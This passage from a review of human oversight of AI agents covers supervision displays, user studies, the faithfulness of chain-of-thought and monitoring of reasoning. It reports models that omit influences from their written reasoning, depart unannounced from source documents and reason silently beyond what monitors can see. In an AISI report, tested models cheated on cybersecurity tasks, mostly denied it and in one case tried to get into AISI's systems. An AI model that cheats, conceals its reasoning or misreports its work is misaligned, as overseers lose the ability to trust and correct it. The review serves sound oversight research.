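The fuller display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The checklist may have caused this, because it was based on the agent's own record and showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. With so few participants, all these estimates are very uncertain.

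Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted the agent's mistakes, so their results depend less on how good the agent was. Thirty-six people used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. Among those who missed one, 79 per cent rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

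Success depended more on time spent. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These counts come from 18 people and tasks of very unequal difficulty.

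Participants also wore a smartwatch, but its heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the defects they caught from those they missed. An adaptive display could therefore not have used these measurements to detect inattention and add detail in response.

Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed which of several agents needed attention. With it, the developers completed work 63 per cent faster and felt more aware of what was happening, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The dashboard mostly improved level 1 information, from which a supervisor can learn that an agent has stopped but not whether its work is right.

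*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a side panel that came closer to level 3 by listing decisions the agent had made without asking. The 16 people who tried it felt more involved and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported a higher workload. In the database example, such a panel might have shown that the instruction "remove duplicates" did not define a duplicate.

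People can also approve an agent's work step by step. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that splits a spreadsheet task into steps that users can check and change. In a test with 16 people, users found errors that a review at the end would have missed. Step-by-step approval suits a spreadsheet task with a few steps better than a migration that runs overnight.

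### How people supervise agents in practice

Interviews suggest that developers do much of their supervising before an agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work, preferring to divide the work into small tasks, agree on a plan, and check the result.

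To save time in the review, they relied on four assumptions:

- The agent did what its plan said.
- Code that passes its tests is correct.
- A quick look will reveal any problem.
- It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects.

One developer said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." That may be sensible for a five-minute task that is easy to test, but in the database migration all four assumptions could fail together. The plan includes the step "remove duplicates", the tests pass because every address is unique, the new table looks tidy, and a supervisor who knows little about databases has no reason to object.

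Still, some evidence beyond the interviews supports agreeing on a plan. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), users rated a coding agent only slightly higher when it showed its plan, but it was 12.8 per cent more likely to misunderstand them when it did not. Correcting a plan also takes much less work than undoing finished work.

Builders of these systems do not agree on what transparency should include. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built teams of agents. Some wanted logs of every message between agents to trace faults. Others thought users mainly needed to know what a system cannot do. Lyons's task model covers this, but the SAT levels do not clearly do so. One participant thought developers needed the details while users needed a summary. In the database example,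 a developer might want to know which agent decided to merge the records, while the shop's manager needs to know that 1,500 customers are about to lose their accounts.

Most participants in these two studies worked for large technology companies. Dhanorkar and colleagues also point out that their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, which made watching the agents less necessary. Agents now take on longer tasks.

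In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people will get worse at supervising agents the more they use them. Agents produce more than people can review and repeatedly ask for approval, so people stop reading what they approve. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills and awareness they need to spot mistakes. Their careless approvals may also become training data for later models. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and help users regain awareness, and employers to rotate supervisors and keep them in practice.

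The first part of this argument fits what developers say about their own habits. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, since much of it comes from older automation, chatbots and self-reports. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, but a single session cannot show a decline over years. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, adding text at each SAT level could worsen the problem by giving people more to skip.

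### Which findings carry over

In the IMPACT experiments, people who rejected Plan A could fall back on Plan B. Richard and colleagues point out that a language-model agent constructs its actions as it goes instead of selecting from a fixed set, so a supervisor who rejects the merge must find another way to handle shared addresses. Reasons should still help people reject bad plans when the supervisor knows something the agent doesn't, provided the stated reasons are accurate. But their effect on final results should be weaker, because a supervisor who notices a mistake must also correct it. The three people who noticed the estimated aquarium price still did not arrive at the right answer.

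Vehicle displays also use a small set of symbols that operators can learn, such as a red line for low fuel. Agents mostly report in free text, which varies from one run to the next and takes time to read. The finding that fuller displays add little or no workload therefore probably won't hold for long written reports. It is more likely to hold for the few kinds of facts that recur in almost every job. A designer could show the number of records affected, the deadline for undoing a change and the age of the last backup, always in the same place and format. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. It uses a graph to show how an agent's changes affect the structure of a project instead of listing more of the agent's activity.

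The number of decisions is a harder problem. In the vehicle experiments, the simulation showed participants which decision to judge. If a migration takes 2,000 steps and each needs ten seconds' attention, checking them all takes five and a half hours. The experimental gains in accuracy cannot carry over to a whole run of that length. They could carry over to a single step, such as the merge, if the agent or a monitor picks it out and the supervisor has time to consider it. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws a similar principle from earlier research, that people should get an overview and be able to open individual steps. But an overview that reads "duplicates merged" would give the supervisor no reason to open that step.

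In an experiment, the experimenter knows how often the agent is wrong, and participants often learn it from feedback after each mission, but nobody knows the error rate for this particular migration. A new model, tool or memory can change that rate from one week to the next, and a couple may not discover for months that their accounts were merged. Richard and colleagues note that people can calibrate their reliance only against a known level of performance. Without regular feedback, then, supervisors' trust probably won't follow the agent's reliability as it did in experiments. They should still tend to check a seemingly reliable agent less often, since that requires only a run of apparent successes. Employers could provide some of the missing feedback by auditing a random sample of finished jobs and telling supervisors how many contained mistakes.

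The last difference is who supervises. Designers made the vehicle displays for trained operators, and even the students in the experiments received instructions and practice. Anyone can start a software agent, including someone who cannot read the code it writes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Technical reasons should therefore be less useful to people without the relevant knowledge. But users can judge assumptions about what they want, because they are the experts on that. A shop manager who has never seen a database can still answer the question "Do two people with the same email address count as one customer?"

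## When an agent's account of its reasoning is inaccurate

When an agent asks the shop manager whether two people can share an email address, the question helps only if the merge depends on the answer. The vehicle experiments rested on the assumption that the reasons on the display were the ones that had produced the agent's proposal. The supporting information in the IMPACT experiments was always accurate, and the Australian Recommender's display showed the errors behind its bad advice, so neither group of participants had to consider whether the agent had reached its plan in some other way.

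### Faulty, ambiguous and unfaithful reports

An agent can reason badly and still report its reasoning truthfully. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The display showed the AI's path, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

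A report can also be true but ambiguous, though a careful reader can at least notice what is missing. RoboLeader's "TOR: 1 [h]" correctly showed that a report of fog was an hour old, but people had to guess whether the fog still mattered. A language model's reasoning may similarly include the fact that the user is a political conservative but not whether this slanted the answer.

Researchers call an account faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. When asked again with a note that a professor favours C, it switches to C and explains the choice only in terms of chemistry. The explanation is unfaithful because it omits the professor's influence, even if its chemistry is correct. A reader who never saw the model choose B can't detect the omission by reading the explanation more carefully.

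### Why planning software mostly avoids the problem

A conventional planner might calculate each drone's arrival time and fuel use, multiply them by weights, and pick the drone with the best total. Its display takes the times, weights and totals from the variables the planner used. The display would show a false reason only if it had a programming error, an outdated copy of the data or a wrong label. It can still oversimplify, as when the Autonomous Squad Member showed only its top motive, but the factors it shows were used in the calculation.

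When a language model explains why it merged some records, it has no stored reason to look up. It writes the explanation the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can shape the answer, but the model can also use information that it never writes about. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, point out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation against them directly.

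Some designs combine the two approaches. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer then runs it, so the steps shown are the steps that produced the answer. The method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, and it doesn't explain the translation. In the database migration, a script that merges all records with the same email address shows which rule the agent applied, but not why the agent chose it.

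### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues (a different group from the developers of the SAT model) tested two models this way in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

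Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

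On average, it did so in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with a range from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
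| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The low figure in the first row is worrying for long jobs, where an agent has to stay consistent with many of its own earlier decisions.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an average of 82.6 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test but 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young's test used more explicit hints and broader criteria for counting a hint as acknowledged, and the model may have changed between the tests. But in both tests, models often left out something that had changed their answer.

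An interface that shows the supervisor only the final answer would hide most of what the models disclosed. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 such cases and found that in 55.4 per cent, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

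Agents get much of their information from tools, and they seem to be less open about using it than about using what the user tells them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result, such as a search of the user's email. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning included a decision to tailor it to the user.

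All 15 models recorded this less often when the clue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. In the migration, the agent would read the project's instruction file with a tool, so its report may leave out the file's influence, which the supervisor needs to know about. Asking for sources does not reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source, the gap narrowed for seven models but widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models reported clues in the user's message less often.

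An agent's reasoning can also look responsible while the agent does something it wasn't asked to do. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source document and did not. Claude Sonnet usually argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was departing from the content. A supervisor who remembers the original instruction could catch Claude's departure by reading its reasoning, but would have to compare GPT-4o's output with the document to catch the same problem.

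### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Models may also not need to write down as much of their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

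Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, reports that GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), links models' ability to reason without writing anything down to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at this unwritten reasoning. If pretraining is the source of the ability, the problem comes with general improvements in the models, and developers can't remove it just by asking for fuller reports.

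An agent can leave out some of its reasoning without giving a false account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether people can follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer, and treats faithfulness separately. A reader may notice a gap when an agent settles a hard question in one line. If the agent then writes a full explanation on request, that explanation hides the gap and is not guaranteed to match how the agent reached its answer.

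### What people do with a wrong explanation

Experiments suggest that people seldom catch such problems and that explanations often make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), groups of 25 people judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Those who saw the AI's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, accepted more of its answers as correct, including wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a milder effect, much like the one in the Australian experiments. Explanations led people to follow more of the AI's correct advice, but people overrode 37.7 per cent of its wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

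Some explanations clearly made people's decisions worse. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations that highlighted important features of a case with ones that gave similar examples. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the important features decided less accurately than people with no AI, while those who saw examples did no worse. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some participants had chosen correctly before the AI suggested a wrong answer. Among these participants, those with no experience of AI switched to the wrong answer 73.3 per cent of the time when shown text explanations. Experienced users switched most often when shown bar charts, 59.0 per cent of the time.

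*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closest to testing unfaithful accounts, because its participants read reasoning with deliberate flaws. They found omissions hardest to detect, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether the reasoning was sound. Unfaithful accounts typically leave something out, and these participants had a better chance of noticing an omission than most supervisors do, because they were looking at an argument with a missing step rather than one that concealed an influence.

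The maze was easier because people could check the path against the walls. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely improve joint decisions, and that they help when they let people verify the answer. By that standard, a level 2 report is most useful when it contains a claim the supervisor can check, such as that the new database allows only one customer per email address. If the claim is true, the reason is sound, whether or not the agent actually used it. But the supervisor still can't tell what the agent will do when that reason no longer applies.

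### What a supervisor can check at each level

Level 1 is the easiest to verify, as long as the tools keep the log and the agent cannot edit it. If the agent reports that it tested the backup, the log shows whether it ran the test. Asking the agent is less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. In one test, which a set-up error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI says this set off a security alert.

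*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. But a log records only what the agent did. Level 1 of the SAT model also includes the agent's current goal, which has to be inferred.

Level 3 predictions can be checked against results. The agent predicted that the merge would leave 238,500 customers, and anyone can count the records after the merge or after a trial run on a copy. Before such a check, a prediction may be persuasive without being accurate. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw predicted outcomes overrode 29.1 per cent of wrong recommendations, compared with 35.1 per cent across all the study's conditions.

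Someone also has to pass the results on to the supervisor. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback found an assistant that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Level 2 is the hardest to check because no log or result records why the agent chose a plan. The best available test is to change the supposed cause and run the agent again. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but it could return numbers higher than "max". The names caused the mistake, which the model made in 26 of 30 attempts but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none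 improved predictions of how such changes would affect its behaviour.

A supervisor can do something similar with the control that Chen and colleagues call directability. If the agent says it must merge the records because the new database requires unique addresses, the supervisor can tell it to assume that the database allows shared addresses and ask for a new plan. If the agent still proposes the merge, the decision probably has another cause, perhaps the instruction to "remove duplicates". The test is imperfect because an agent may have two sufficient reasons and mention only one, and its plans may vary from run to run. Supervisors also won't take the time to run the test on every step.

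### Are imperfect reasoning reports still useful?

Defenders of written reasoning reply that it can be useful without being perfect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls it a new but fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says monitoring reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe it as proven to work on today's reasoning models.

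Some arithmetic shows how far this reply holds. Suppose that an improper influence, such as an instruction planted in a web page, affects 10 jobs out of 100, that the reasoning never mentions such an influence when there was none, and that somebody reads all of it. The first three rates below are Young's figures for the best model, the average and the worst model. The last comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that when training increased a model's use of hints to earn rewards, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

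| How often the reasoning mentions the influence | Affected jobs caught, out of 10 | Share of the remaining jobs that are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 89.9% | 9.0 | 1.1% |
| 69.7% | 7.0 | 3.3% |
| 39.7% | 4.0 | 6.3% |
| 2% | 0.2 | 9.8% |

Even the worst model in Young's test would reveal four of the ten affected jobs, which is useful. The value of a clean report varies more between models. With the best model, a clean report cuts the risk from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but with a model that reveals only 2 per cent of affected jobs, it barely changes the risk. Supervisors rarely know which rate applies to their agent.

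Gema and colleagues tested the reply more directly by having another AI model, the monitor, look for answers that had been tailored to a user's preferences. Its score was how often it rated a tailored answer as more suspicious than an untailored one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The monitor scored 71 to 73 per cent when it could read the reasoning. Without the reasoning, it scored only one or two points lower when the clue was in the user's message, and not reliably lower when the clue came through a tool. A weaker monitor scored two to three points higher with the reasoning than without it in every condition.

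An agent's account of its reasoning is hard to check, because a model can slant an answer without planning to. Written reasoning should reveal more about misbehaviour that takes many steps to work out, though this advantage will shrink as models work out more without writing it down. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main evidence that something has gone wrong.

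How much an agent's reasoning helps human readers also depends on its format. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study with 50 participants, plain step-by-step text helped people find errors better than the displays of reasoning they preferred. The reasoning is still worth keeping and searching for warning signs, but a tidy explanation is no reason to skip the log or the test on a copy.
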